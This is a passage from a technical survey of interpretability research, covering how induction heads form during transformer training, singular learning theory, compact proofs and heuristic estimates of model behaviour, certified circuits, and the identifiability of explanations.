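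An ordinary transformer needs two layers for this, because the C holds no information about the B until step 1 is complete. The procedure works for any tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in the training data.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define induction heads by their behaviour. They give the model a string of random tokens twice and check whether, on the second pass, a head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and raises that token's logit. This definition covers heads with different wiring. In GPT-2, they saw signs of a version in which an earlier head copies the *position* of the current token's previous occurrence and the induction head attends one place after it.

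### A sudden improvement

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion weights. They measured in-context learning, meaning how much a model's predictions improve as it reads more of a text, as the gap between the loss on the 50th token and the loss on the 500th. The gap was below 0.15 early in training, rose to roughly 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then hardly changed. The smaller models changed at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. A gap of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The change made a visible bump in the overall loss curve.

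Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the models' predictions changed as you would expect if these heads were responsible. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursleys", a name that had already appeared. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Two changes can coincide without one causing the other, so Olsson and colleagues also tested for a causal link. They modified the architecture so that each head could blend a token's key with the previous token's key. This replaces the previous-token head, so an induction head can form in a single layer. One-layer models normally develop neither induction heads nor much in-context learning, but with this change they developed both, and two-layer models developed them earlier than usual. In a separate test, removing the induction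 heads from small attention-only models removed almost all of their in-context learning.

The ablation is the stronger evidence that the finished model needs the heads. But as Barez and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the heads' formation caused the ability to appear. The architectural change is better evidence for that.

Neither test covers large models well. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models and saved only about 15 snapshots of each run, so changes that seem simultaneous could have happened at different points in training. As a rival explanation, they suggest that this may be when a model first learns to combine layers, which would produce induction heads and several other mechanisms at once. They rate the evidence that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning as strong for small attention-only models but only correlational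 for large ones. Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt later attributed learning from a few worked examples to a different set of heads, as Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider note in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025).

### Why the last step is learned first

Theorists wanted to know why gradient descent builds this circuit and why it takes so long to start. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) generated text from the character pairs in Shakespeare, but in each sequence a few "trigger" characters were always followed by an output character chosen for that sequence. For example, "a" might always be followed by "b" in one sequence and by "k" in the next. When the triggers were the same across sequences, a two-layer transformer predicted these outputs with over 99% accuracy after their first appearance, while a one-layer transformer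 was about 55% accurate.

To analyse the training, they treated each table of weights as an associative memory, which stores pairs of directions:

W = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ uᵢᵀ

Multiplying W by the input direction uᵢ gives mainly the output directions vⱼ stored with it. This works when the input directions are nearly at right angles. Random directions in 128 dimensions meet this condition, with a typical overlap of about 0.09, so Bietti and colleagues froze the token vectors and several weight tables at random values and trained only the rest.

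The simplified network learned the ordinary character pairs first. It then learned the induction circuit from the output backwards, starting with the output table, which turns an attended character into a prediction, followed by the attention in the second layer and then the previous-token attention in the first layer. When Bietti and colleagues froze the output table, the attention tables learned nothing.

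The order makes sense given the gradient available at each step. Before training, a head spreads its attention evenly and passes on an average of the whole context. That average includes the right character, which gives the output table a weak but consistent signal. Attending to the right place lowers the loss only after the output table can use what the head passes on from there. Bietti and colleagues proved that three gradient steps in this order are enough to build the circuit, assuming unlimited data and their other simplifications. They also found that the circuit formed more slowly when there were fewer triggers or the triggers were rare.

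Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) made the task probabilistic in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*. Each training sequence came from a new Markov chain with two or three possible tokens and random probabilities. In a Markov chain, the next token depends only on the current one. Suppose the sequence so far is a b a b a b a. Three of the seven tokens are b, so a model that counts single tokens gives b a probability of about 0.43. All three tokens that have followed a are b, so a model that counts pairs gives b a probability of (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.8, using the standard correction for a small sample.

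Transformers passed through these strategies in order. They started with equal probabilities, used single-token counts for a long time, and then switched quickly to pair counts. Edelman and colleagues suspected that relying on single-token counts delayed the switch. When they changed the training data so that single-token counts were useless, the transformers learned pair counts much faster, even when tested on the original kind of data.

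Edelman and colleagues' mathematical model kept only one table for the second layer and one list of numbers for how far back the first layer attends. In this model, too, the second layer learns first. The model also predicts that the first layer, while learning to attend one token back, will temporarily favour every odd distance (1, 3, 5 and so on), even though only a distance of 1 is useful for the final solution. They then found the same pattern in real transformers, which is good evidence that the simplified model captures something about how transformers train.

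Two other studies examined the role of the training data. *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* (Reddy, 2024) used a classification task that a network could solve either from examples in its input (in-context learning) or from associations stored in its weights. Earlier experiments had found that in-context learning depends on properties of the training data that language also has, such as items that appear in bursts and many categories. Reddy reproduced these effects in a minimal attention-only network, then reduced the induction head to a model with three adjustable strengths, which still learned abruptly.

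*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024), by Eshaan Nichani and colleagues, has the most general proof. In its task, a fixed hidden graph determines which earlier token each token depends on, while the probabilities change from sequence to sequence. If the graph is a tree, gradient descent on a simplified two-layer transformer stores the graph in the first attention layer. The proof works because the gradient automatically computes a measure of dependence between every pair of positions:

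χ² = Σ P(x, y)² / (P(x) P(y)) − 1

Suppose each token is 0 or 1 and matches the one before it 90% of the time. The measure of dependence is 0.64 for neighbours and 0.41 for tokens two places apart. Dependence can only weaken as it passes through an intermediate token, so the largest values identify the direct links. When every token depends directly on the one before it, the first layer becomes a previous-token head.

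### Putting a number on the wait

These theories explain the order of events, and a few more recent results address their timing. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a simplified transformer to take N pairs of items and labels, followed by one of the items, and output the matching label. Assuming unlimited symmetrical data and weights that start at zero, they proved that 19 numbers determine all the network's weights throughout training. For 64-dimensional items, the network has 114,688 weights.

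In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers ended up large, and together they form an induction head. Muşat and colleagues then proved how long each takes to grow when the other 16 are fixed at zero:

- The strength of the output grows first, after a time proportional to N. The right label is one of many things in the initial average, so its signal is proportional to 1/N.
- The second layer's attention grows next, after a time proportional to N². It depends on what the untrained first layer passes on, which is diluted by another factor of N.
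- The first layer's attention grows last, soon after the second layer's.

The total wait therefore grows as N², so doubling the number of pairs makes it about four times as long. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) measured the wait on a similar task and fitted

time = 0.55 × (vocabulary size)^0.79 × (number of pairs)^2.25

Here, doubling the pairs multiplies the wait by 4.8. The two set-ups differ, so this is reasonable agreement.

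Language models train on ordinary text, which isn't arranged in pairs. Aoyama and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models with different settings, added existing models of up to 7 billion weights, and fitted a formula for when induction heads start to form:

updates = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the number of sequences in each update and C is the length of each sequence in tokens. Model size made no significant difference. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 128 sequences, it gives about 1,300 updates but 170 million tokens. The correlation between predicted and observed token counts was 0.986.

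Longer sequences make the heads form *earlier* here, which seems to contradict Muşat and colleagues. Aoyama and colleagues explain that a longer stretch of text makes the right token harder to find but also provides more tokens per update and more repetition. These benefits seem to outweigh the added difficulty in ordinary text, whereas only the difficulty increases in Muşat's task.

The formula was fitted to data, not derived from theory, and it may not transfer to other training set-ups. Olsson and colleagues' small models used about a million tokens per update in sequences of 8,192. For those settings the formula predicts the change at about 0.4 billion tokens, but it happened at 1 to 3 billion. The sequences were longer than any that Aoyama and colleagues trained on, and the learning rate was still rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens, which could easily have caused a delay. *When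 Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) also found different timings in three models that each use about a billion weights to process a token. Several strong induction heads were in place by about 6 billion tokens in Pythia, 23 billion in OLMo and 20 billion in OLMoE. These figures are upper limits on when formation began, because they come from widely spaced snapshots and describe heads that had already formed.

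Aoyama and colleagues can also roughly predict whether the heads will form from how often a token reappears in the context and how often the token that followed it last time follows it again. Their fitted boundary requires the same token to follow about 37% of the time if 10% of positions contain a repeated token, and 89% of the time if only 1% do. But even with very high repetition, the attention pattern of an induction head didn't appear when each token was statistically independent of the one before.

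Induction heads don't seem to need special data to form abruptly. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training samples contributed most to the heads and found them spread evenly over the run. Influential samples from early or late in training worked just as well when the experimenters moved them into the 100 steps when the heads emerged. The heads kept developing even when the experimenters masked 95% of the samples in that window. This fits the theories above, in which each part of the circuit grows slowly until the others are in place. The plateaus in Saxe and colleagues' deep linear networks arise in a similar way.

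### Singular learning theory

These theories all start from a known circuit, but singular learning theory starts from the shape of the loss, so in principle it applies to mechanisms that nobody has identified yet.

Many settings of a network's weights can compute the same function. For example, if a network has two weights, a and b, and outputs abx, the settings (2, 3) and (1, 6) both give 6x. All the settings that give 6x form a curve instead of a single point. Larger networks have many more ways to change the weights without changing the function. If a neuron's output weight is zero, for instance, its input weights can take any value.

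The *learning coefficient*, λ, measures how much the weights can change around a solution without raising the loss much. The volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss is roughly proportional to ε^λ when ε is small, so a lower λ means there are more such settings. If a model has one weight w and its loss is w², the loss stays below 0.0001 when w is within 0.01 of zero, and λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, w can be anywhere within 0.1 of zero, and λ is 1/4. Theorists call a solution with a lower λ more degenerate. In a conventional statistical model with d weights that all matter separately, λ is d/2.

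For a Bayesian learner, which gives every setting of the weights a probability, you can compare two regions of settings by their free energies:

F = −ln ∫ e^(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw

Here n is the number of examples, L the average loss, φ the probability before any data, and the integral covers the region. The region with the lower F is more probable, by a factor of e raised to the difference. When n is large,

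F ≈ nL + λ ln n

where L is now the loss at the best point in the region. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards degeneracy. The first grows much faster, so a rough but roomy solution can win at first and lose later. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 10, while solution B has a loss of 0.45 and λ = 50:

| Examples | F for A | F for B | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 569 | 795 | A |
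| 7,100 | 3,639 | 3,638 | About equal |
| 10,000 | 5,092 | 4,961 | B |

At 7,000 examples the odds are about 60 to 1 in favour of A, and at 7,200 they are more than 100 to 1 in favour of B. A Bayesian learner can therefore switch abruptly from one solution to another even though the amount of data grows gradually.

To forecast the switch, you need the loss and λ of B before the learner has found B. Nobody can calculate these for an unknown mechanism in a language model. Researchers use the theory to detect and interpret changes, but they can't yet use it to predict when a change will happen.

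### Watching structure develop

Developmental interpretability applies these ideas to networks as they train. Its main measurement is the *local learning coefficient*, the value of λ near one particular set of weights. Counting the volume directly is impossible in a large network, so researchers use an estimator from Edmund Lau and colleagues:

1. Start from the trained weights w*.
2. Take many small steps that combine the gradient, random noise and a pull back towards w*.
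3. Average the loss over the settings visited, and calculate λ̂ = nβ × (average loss − loss at w*), where β is usually 1/ln n.

With n = 10,000, nβ is about 1,086. If the average loss is 0.02 above the loss at w*, the estimate is about 22. In a very degenerate region, the steps move further from w* without raising the loss much, so the estimate is lower.

Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked this coefficient through the training of a small two-layer language model and used its turning points to divide the run into stages. The model learned common pairs of tokens, then longer phrases, then developed previous-token heads, followed by induction heads. The coefficient mostly rose as the loss fell, as in the switch from A to B, but it fell slightly while the previous-token heads were developing. The solution reached in that stage had both a lower loss and a lower coefficient than the one before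 it, so it should have been preferable at any large n, and the free energy alone can't explain why training reached it late.

George Wang and colleagues then estimated the coefficient for one attention head at a time, and for particular kinds of text such as code. The heads' curves separated during training, and heads with the same job tended to have similar curves. The curves helped identify which heads memorised phrases and which did induction.

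More recent work measures *susceptibilities*, which describe how a component of the network responds to a slight change in the mix of training data. If you add a little more code to the data, for example, some heads respond much more strongly than others. *Structural Inference* (2025) used these responses to recover groups of heads with already known functions in a transformer with 3 million weights. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) found 510 interpretable clusters of responses in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights, and 50.8% of them matched sparse autoencoder features. The clusters stayed coherent when measured with models of up to 1.4 billion weights, although the detailed analysis covers only the small one. By November 2026, researchers were also working on larger models, in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026).

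Agreement of about half is hard to interpret because sparse autoencoders aren't a reliable standard for comparison. Changing the training is a better test. *Patterning* (2026), by Wang and Daniel Murfet, runs the calculation in reverse to find which data would produce a desired change in structure. In a small language model, giving some data more weight made the induction circuit form earlier or later. On an artificial task with brackets, the researchers could choose which of two algorithms the network learned by targeting the algorithms' learning coefficients. It may therefore be possible to speed up or delay a mechanism's formation before anyone can predict its timing.

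### Does the theory apply to real networks?

A Bayesian learner compares all the regions at once, whereas gradient descent follows a path from one starting point and may never reach the most probable region. Also, n in the formula is the number of examples, not the number of training steps. Wang and Murfet acknowledge in a footnote that their reasoning assumes gradient descent finds the solutions that the Bayesian calculation favours. In the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory*, a defender of the theory predicted that the probabilities of regions will turn out to govern the paths of gradient descent "to a significant degree", but conceded that this work "remains in the future". The patterning experiments give the prediction some support but don't establish it, since other theories also imply that changing the data changes which mechanisms form and when.

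A more technical dispute is whether nL + λ ln n is a good approximation at realistic values of n. Suppose a weight has the loss w⁴ + 0.001w². The 0.001w² term dominates near zero, so λ is 1/2 in the limit of unlimited data. But this happens only where the loss is below about one in a million, so the term's effect appears only with well over a million examples. With 10,000 examples, the weight behaves almost as if λ were 1/4. A large network may have directions with every degree of curvature, in which case no number of examples would separate the flat ones cleanly from the rest.

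A sceptic in the same discussion objected that the theory studies the limit of infinite data, which is the opposite of a network with far more weights than it needs. The defender called this description misleading, because the theory's main content is that the geometry of the average loss affects learning from finite datasets. The defender added that physicists routinely use similar expansions with success, and that experiments should determine whether one works at a given dataset size. The sceptic answered that solvable examples could settle this too, and guessed that networks usually generalise before the terms that the theory treats as leading become the largest. The sceptic also expected to prove a generalisation result with Dmitry Vaintrob that doesn't use local geometry, though this work was unpublished and unfinished. The exchange ended without an agreed test. The defender's comparison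 with physics shows only that the approximation could work.

Even if the approximation is sound, λ̂ may not measure λ. The sceptic said it would not be surprising if the estimates were far from the true coefficient, and *Structural Inference* names the quality of the sampling as its main limitation. The sampler visits only a small neighbourhood, and the result can depend on its step size and the strength of the pull back to w*. A poor estimate of λ can still be useful, because it measures how much the loss rises when the weights are randomly disturbed. Physicists would recognise this as a kind of heat capacity. Researchers could vary β to test whether λ̂ estimates λ or only measures this sensitivity. If the theory's approximation holds, the extra loss shrinks in proportion to 1/(nβ) and the estimate stays the same. If the estimate changes with β, it may still mark the stages of training,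 but researchers shouldn't put it into the free-energy formula.

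## Can an account of a mechanism be turned into a guarantee?

Most evidence for a mechanism comes from the inputs a researcher tested, but a guarantee also has to cover the untested ones. If a network is very small, you can get a guarantee by running the network on every possible input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether understanding the network lets you prove nearly as much with far less computation. If it does, you can also use the proof to judge an account of the mechanism, since a good account should permit a short proof of a strong claim about accuracy.

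### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average the models were right on 99.92% of sequences. The team took one model apart, found a simple algorithm, and confirmed it in the others:

- The head attends far more to large numbers than to small ones. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so 60 gets roughly 230,000 times as much attention as 50.
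- The head copies what it attends to into the output. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but one of these is the largest of the four in only about 0.01% of sequences.

The *brute-force* proof ignores the algorithm and runs the model on all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million.

The *cubic* proof uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. Take the sequence 5, 20, 60, 17. Suppose the model is right on every simpler sequence that ends in 17, has 60 as its largest number and contains at most one of 5 and 20. Then it must also be right on the original, because if 60 scores highest in each of the simpler cases, it also scores highest in a weighted average of them. The proof therefore needs to check only about 87,000 combinations of a largest number, a last number and one other, assuming the worst order for each.

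The *sub-cubic* proofs do not go through even these combinations one by one. They use the finding that attention depends on the size of the number attended to and hardly at all on the last number, so they can check many small numbers at once.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Best sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |

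Anything the account leaves out weakens the guarantee, because the proof assumes that an unexplained part takes whatever value most harms the model's performance. An ordinary ablation doesn't make this worst-case assumption. An account should be judged on both the length of the proof and the strength of the bound, since a one-line proof can show that any model is at least 0% accurate.

Gross and colleagues also counted how many numbers would still have to be measured to describe a model completely, assuming the account is correct. The brute-force proof leaves about a billion such numbers, the cubic proof 16,000 and the sub-cubic proof 8,000. Proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds for models that fitted the simple attention pattern more closely, although the relationship was moderate (R² = 0.41 in the clearest case).

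### Why small errors compound

The sub-cubic proof guarantees 25 percentage points less accuracy than the cubic proof. Part of the loss comes from splitting a calculation into pieces and taking the worst case of each. Suppose one part of a network adds y to a score and another subtracts y, give or take 1, where y is between 0 and 63. The total can't fall below −1. But a proof that treats the parts separately lets y be 0 in the first and 63 in the second, so it has to allow for a total of −64. Gross and colleagues recovered much of this loss by moving the average effect of y from one part to the other before taking worst cases. Without this step, the guarantee drops from 70.2% to 34.9%.

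The trick needs a pattern, and some errors have none. A model's attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights. Each table is roughly one main pattern plus a small, structureless remainder, and the remainder in the final product is small too. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each table separately, the limit they could prove on the combined remainder was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee useless.

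A rough calculation shows why. Each entry in the product of two 32-wide tables is a sum of 32 terms. If the terms have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the sum is about √32, or 5.7, times the size of one term. If you know only their sizes, you have to allow for all 32 having the same sign, which makes the worst case 5.7 times the typical case. That ratio grows to 32 after two multiplications and 181 after three, and large language models chain together many more. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

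Chun Hei Yip and colleagues have since applied compact proofs to modular addition, and other researchers have applied them to more general group operations, such as combining rearrangements of objects. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), both projects produced useful bounds, and more detailed explanations gave better bounds. People have had to write each proof by hand, which is the main obstacle for larger models. The paper explores building proofs from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder.

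### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst cases with typical ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded their project, has built its research programme around this idea. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. A proof has to cover every way the parts could interact, including accidental ones, and it is very hard to prove that a hidden pattern does not exist. A *heuristic explanation* instead gives a best guess, assuming there is no pattern until someone points one out. For example, you would guess without a proof that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. Such a guess may change when someone finds more structure. For the largest-number models, ARC's estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did.

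ARC grades these explanations in bits of surprise. Its example is a logic circuit with 8 inputs that outputs TRUE in all 256 possible cases:

- With no explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coins all landing heads, or 256 bits.
- The last gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs. Noticing this costs 1 bit and leaves 106.25, for a total of 107.25.
- One half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other. Noticing every matching part brings the cost of the explanation to 23 bits and leaves no surprise, because "A or not A" is always true.

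The complexity of an explanation corresponds to the length of a proof, and the surprise that remains corresponds to the looseness of the proof's bound. Measuring complexity and surprise in the same unit lets us identify the best explanation.

The practical aim is to estimate how often a model will do something catastrophic when the event is too rare to turn up in tests. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a failure that requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Finding the failure rate by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, using about 3 million samples in total, and multiply the results. The explanations ARC needs for real networks may be as large as the networks themselves. ARC doesn't expect people to understand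 them and would have an algorithm read them instead.

The central conjecture of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the *matching sampling principle*, is that such an algorithm can always do at least as well as random sampling. The evidence so far comes mostly from networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that tracks an approximate probability distribution through the layers without running the network on any input. For a single ReLU neuron whose input follows a standard bell curve, a formula gives the average output as 0.399. Sampling would need about 3,400 inputs to estimate that average with a typical error of 0.01.

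For wide random networks of a fixed depth, ARC proved that its method beats sampling by a factor proportional to the width. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It also sometimes estimated the probability of events 100 times too rare for sampling to detect, to within 30%. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) extended the general approach to other random problems, such as counting the solutions of random logic puzzles. ARC also launched a public contest to improve its estimators, which later moved to larger random networks, with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*).

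Trained networks are much harder because training creates patterns that the method doesn't track. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) reports that the largest trained model ARC more or less fully understands has 32 weights, and that substantial effort had not produced the same understanding of a model with 432 weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the hoped-for solution, which is to detect structure as training adds it, pass it to the estimator as "advice", estimate the probability of catastrophe, and train the model to lower that estimate. This would depend on knowledge about training that theorists are trying to develop, and nobody has yet built such a pipeline for a realistic model.

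ARC's latest result is negative. In the note *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (4 December 2026), Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues had hoped to show that a mechanistic estimator can always do slightly better than sampling. The squared error of sampling after n samples is proportional to 1/n, so its running total grows without limit, as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. The stronger conjecture was that some mechanistic estimator always keeps this total finite. Hilton and colleagues found such estimators for several problems, but an internal OpenAI model then found a counterexample to the general claim. They checked the counterexample in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

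The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, and Hilton and colleagues regard it as only a small setback for ARC's wider programme. But it removes a convenient test for whether a method is mechanistic. The term still has no formal definition, and they had hoped to replace it with "strictly better than sampling", a property AI systems could search for directly. The test was already imperfect, since some methods beat random sampling by choosing their samples cleverly, without using any mechanism.

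### Certified circuits

Compact proofs cover every possible input to a tiny model, but researchers can also aim for a narrower guarantee in a somewhat larger one. A typical circuit search removes components one at a time and keeps each removal if the output barely changes on a sample of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) replaces the sample with a region around each input, such as every image that results from slightly changing the brightness of the pixels. A program called a verifier then proves a limit on how much the outputs of the circuit and the full network can differ when both receive the same input from that region.

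They tested the method on image classifiers. Circuits from ordinary sampling often failed somewhere in the region:

| Images | Sampled circuits that hold throughout | Components, sampled / certified | Time per circuit, sampled / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.23 seconds / 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.31 seconds / 10 minutes |
| Road signs | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.11 seconds / 17 minutes |
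| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 seconds / 3 minutes |

The certified circuits all hold throughout the region by construction, and they are only slightly larger than uncertified ones. Hadad and colleagues can also certify a circuit against every value that the disabled components could take in a region, instead of only zero or the average. On CIFAR-10, 46.4% of the circuits found by setting components to zero passed this test, as did 33.3% of those found with averages. But these guarantees apply only near the chosen images, and current verifiers can't handle the largest models.

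Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied verification to language models one layer at a time. They examined sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which approximate an MLP block using sparse features. They first looked for synonym swaps that would change which features were active. In one example, a small change to a sentence about growing a pathogen "culture" activated features for workplace culture instead. In GPT-2's worst layer, replacing one word left only about 8 or 9 of the 20 strongest autoencoder features in place.

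They then enclosed the internal states that such synonyms produce in a continuous region and proved a limit on how far the autoencoder's reconstruction could be from the model's real activations. Retraining one GPT-2 autoencoder to lower this limit cut it by about 90%. Even so, they could guarantee the survival of only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features under a change of synonyms. The autoencoder is not the only cause, since GPT-2's own predicted next word changed in 21% of the single-synonym substitutions.

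These are real guarantees about real language models, but each one assumes that the region at its layer contains all the relevant states. Verifiers can't yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff built the regions from states they had observed. They present an end-to-end guarantee as a goal.

### When several explanations pass

A certified circuit may still be one of many. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Six components feed an XOR, which outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

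- Component 1 outputs x₂.
- Components 2 and 3 both output x₁.
- Components 4 and 5 both output 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ.
- Component 6 always outputs 0.

The network's output is always x₂. Component 1 alone produces this output when the other components are set to 0. So does any pair that combines component 2 or 3 with component 4 or 5. Each of these five circuits matches the network on every input, and would stop matching if any of its components were removed. The first circuit suggests that the network reads x₂ directly, while the other four suggest that it compares the inputs and then uses x₁ to undo the comparison.

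Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that many incompatible circuits in a neural network can pass the same tests. This happens because a test of outputs checks only what a circuit computes, and there may be many ways to compute the same thing. Lee and colleagues describe a similar problem with features, where several may appear to control one behaviour and there is no principled way to choose between them.

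A stricter test can help by letting the disabled components in the example take any combination of the values they can output. All five small circuits then fail, and the only circuit that passes and has no removable part consists of components 1 to 5. This answer is unique, but it includes parts that cancel out. Alternatively, a researcher can report all the circuits that pass and claim only what they have in common.

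You could also ask for the smallest circuit, though it may be impossible to find in practice. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Federico Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding certain kinds of circuit is computationally intractable in the worst case. Neural networks can encode arbitrary logic puzzles, so a method that quickly found such circuits in every network would also quickly solve puzzles for which no fast general method is known.

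There are two ways to avoid the worst case. One is to settle for a weaker result. Suppose the 144 heads are added one at a time. The circuit fails with no heads and passes with all of them, so at some point adding a single head must make it pass. A binary search finds such a point in about eight tests. The heads added by then include at least one that is necessary, but many of the others may be useless.

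The other approach is to use structure that real networks may have. Hadad and colleagues proved that if adding components never breaks a circuit, removing them one at a time leads to a circuit from which no group of components can be removed without breaking it. They also gave conditions under which their certified tests have this property. The XOR example lacks it under the simpler test, because component 1 works alone but fails when you add component 2. Even with this property, the result may not be the smallest circuit. Finding the smallest requires a slower search for small groups of components, where every working circuit must contain at least one component from each group. In their experiments, this search sometimes proved that a circuit was as small as possible.

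Causal abstraction has a different weakness. Its tests need an alignment map, which translates between the network's activations and the variables of a simpler model. Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that if the map can be any function, causal abstraction becomes trivial, because almost any algorithm can be made to fit the network.

To see why, suppose a network computes whether three bits contain an odd number of 1s, and its first layer only stores the bits. A researcher proposes that this layer already computes whether the first two bits differ. A complicated map can read 1, 0, 1 from the layer, calculate that the first two bits differ, and report the result as the layer's variable. To test the effect of changing the variable to "same", the map writes back 1, 1, 1. The later layers then give the answer that the proposed model predicts, so the test succeeds even though the map compared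 the bits and the layer did not. Another map would make the same layer appear to have compared the last two bits.

Restricting the map to linear functions blocks this trick, because no linear function of two bits can compute whether they differ. But the test then misses any variable the network doesn't represent linearly. A sensible check is to fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights. If the algorithm fits that network too, the match isn't evidence of a mechanism.

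### Two proposed foundations

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to handle such ambiguities with causal inference. They say a researcher should state two things before running an experiment: the *estimand*, which is the exact quantity that would answer the question, and the explanations that would fit the available evidence equally well. The estimand is *identifiable* if it has the same value under all of those explanations. For example, the effect of disabling a circuit on a model's responses to a set of prompts may be identifiable even when "the circuit responsible for refusal" is not.

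Identifiability also explains why it is difficult to find meaningful features from activations alone. Suppose two hidden variables, sentiment and topic, follow independent bell curves of equal width. A plot of many examples is a round cloud. The cloud looks the same after a 45-degree rotation of the axes, so no amount of data is enough to determine which axes are sentiment and topic. Pairs of texts that differ only in sentiment remove the ambiguity, because the difference within each pair points along the sentiment axis.

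Sparse shift autoencoders, which Joshi and others introduced in 2025, learn from pairs of this kind. A theorem guarantees that, under the method's assumptions, it recovers the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the method can't separate them. The guarantee doesn't depend on the size of the model, but Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that whether its assumptions hold in practice is an open question. The same limitation applies to the conditions under which ordinary sparse autoencoders recover the right features.

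Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, draw on physics instead. Physicists use *coarse-graining* to describe a magnet or a gas without tracking every atom. They average over fine details and keep what still matters at a larger scale. Renormalisation is a set of methods for doing this step by step. Suppose each of 10,000 atoms points up (+1) or down (−1) at random, with a slight common tilt that shifts the average by 0.05. In an average over 100 atoms, the random part is about 0.1, which is large enough to hide the tilt. Over all 10,000 it is about 0.01, so the tilt is easy to see. A physicist would call the tilt relevant and the random part irrelevant.

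Greenspan and colleagues, several of them at PrincInt, hope to find a similar ordering in neural networks. Larger sparse autoencoders split features into more specific ones, such as "scientist" into Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. They compare this to looking at a physical system at a finer resolution. If researchers could prove that details below some scale have little effect above it, they would have a principled reason to ignore them. This would address the compounding errors in compact proofs.

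Despite its title, the paper is a research agenda and doesn't establish such a guarantee for a trained network. The meaning of "scale" is also unclear. In a magnet it is distance, but in a language model it might be the length of a passage, the strength of a pattern in the activations, or some combination. Greenspan and colleagues accept that the wrong choice could produce descriptions that are harder to understand than the original network, and say the framework should provide guarantees "or at least diagnostics". The causal approach is more developed because it already has theorems with stated conditions.

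### What AI-written proofs change

AI has made proofs much easier to write in 2026. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) started from a transformer trained on modular addition. A linear probe could read parity (odd or even) only weakly from single attention heads but almost perfectly from all of them together. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol how many heads a one-layer, attention-only transformer needs to compute a given yes-or-no function of n bits.

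The model derived the main results in a single run of about nine and a half hours, without access to web search. Each head contributes a ratio of two linear expressions in the bits. With H heads, multiplying through by the denominators gives a polynomial of degree at most H. Parity switches between yes and no n times as the number of 1s rises from 0 to n, and a polynomial of degree H can't change sign n times unless H is at least n. Parity on 8 bits therefore needs 8 heads, while majority, which switches only once, needs one. The model then helped translate the results into Lean, which checked them.

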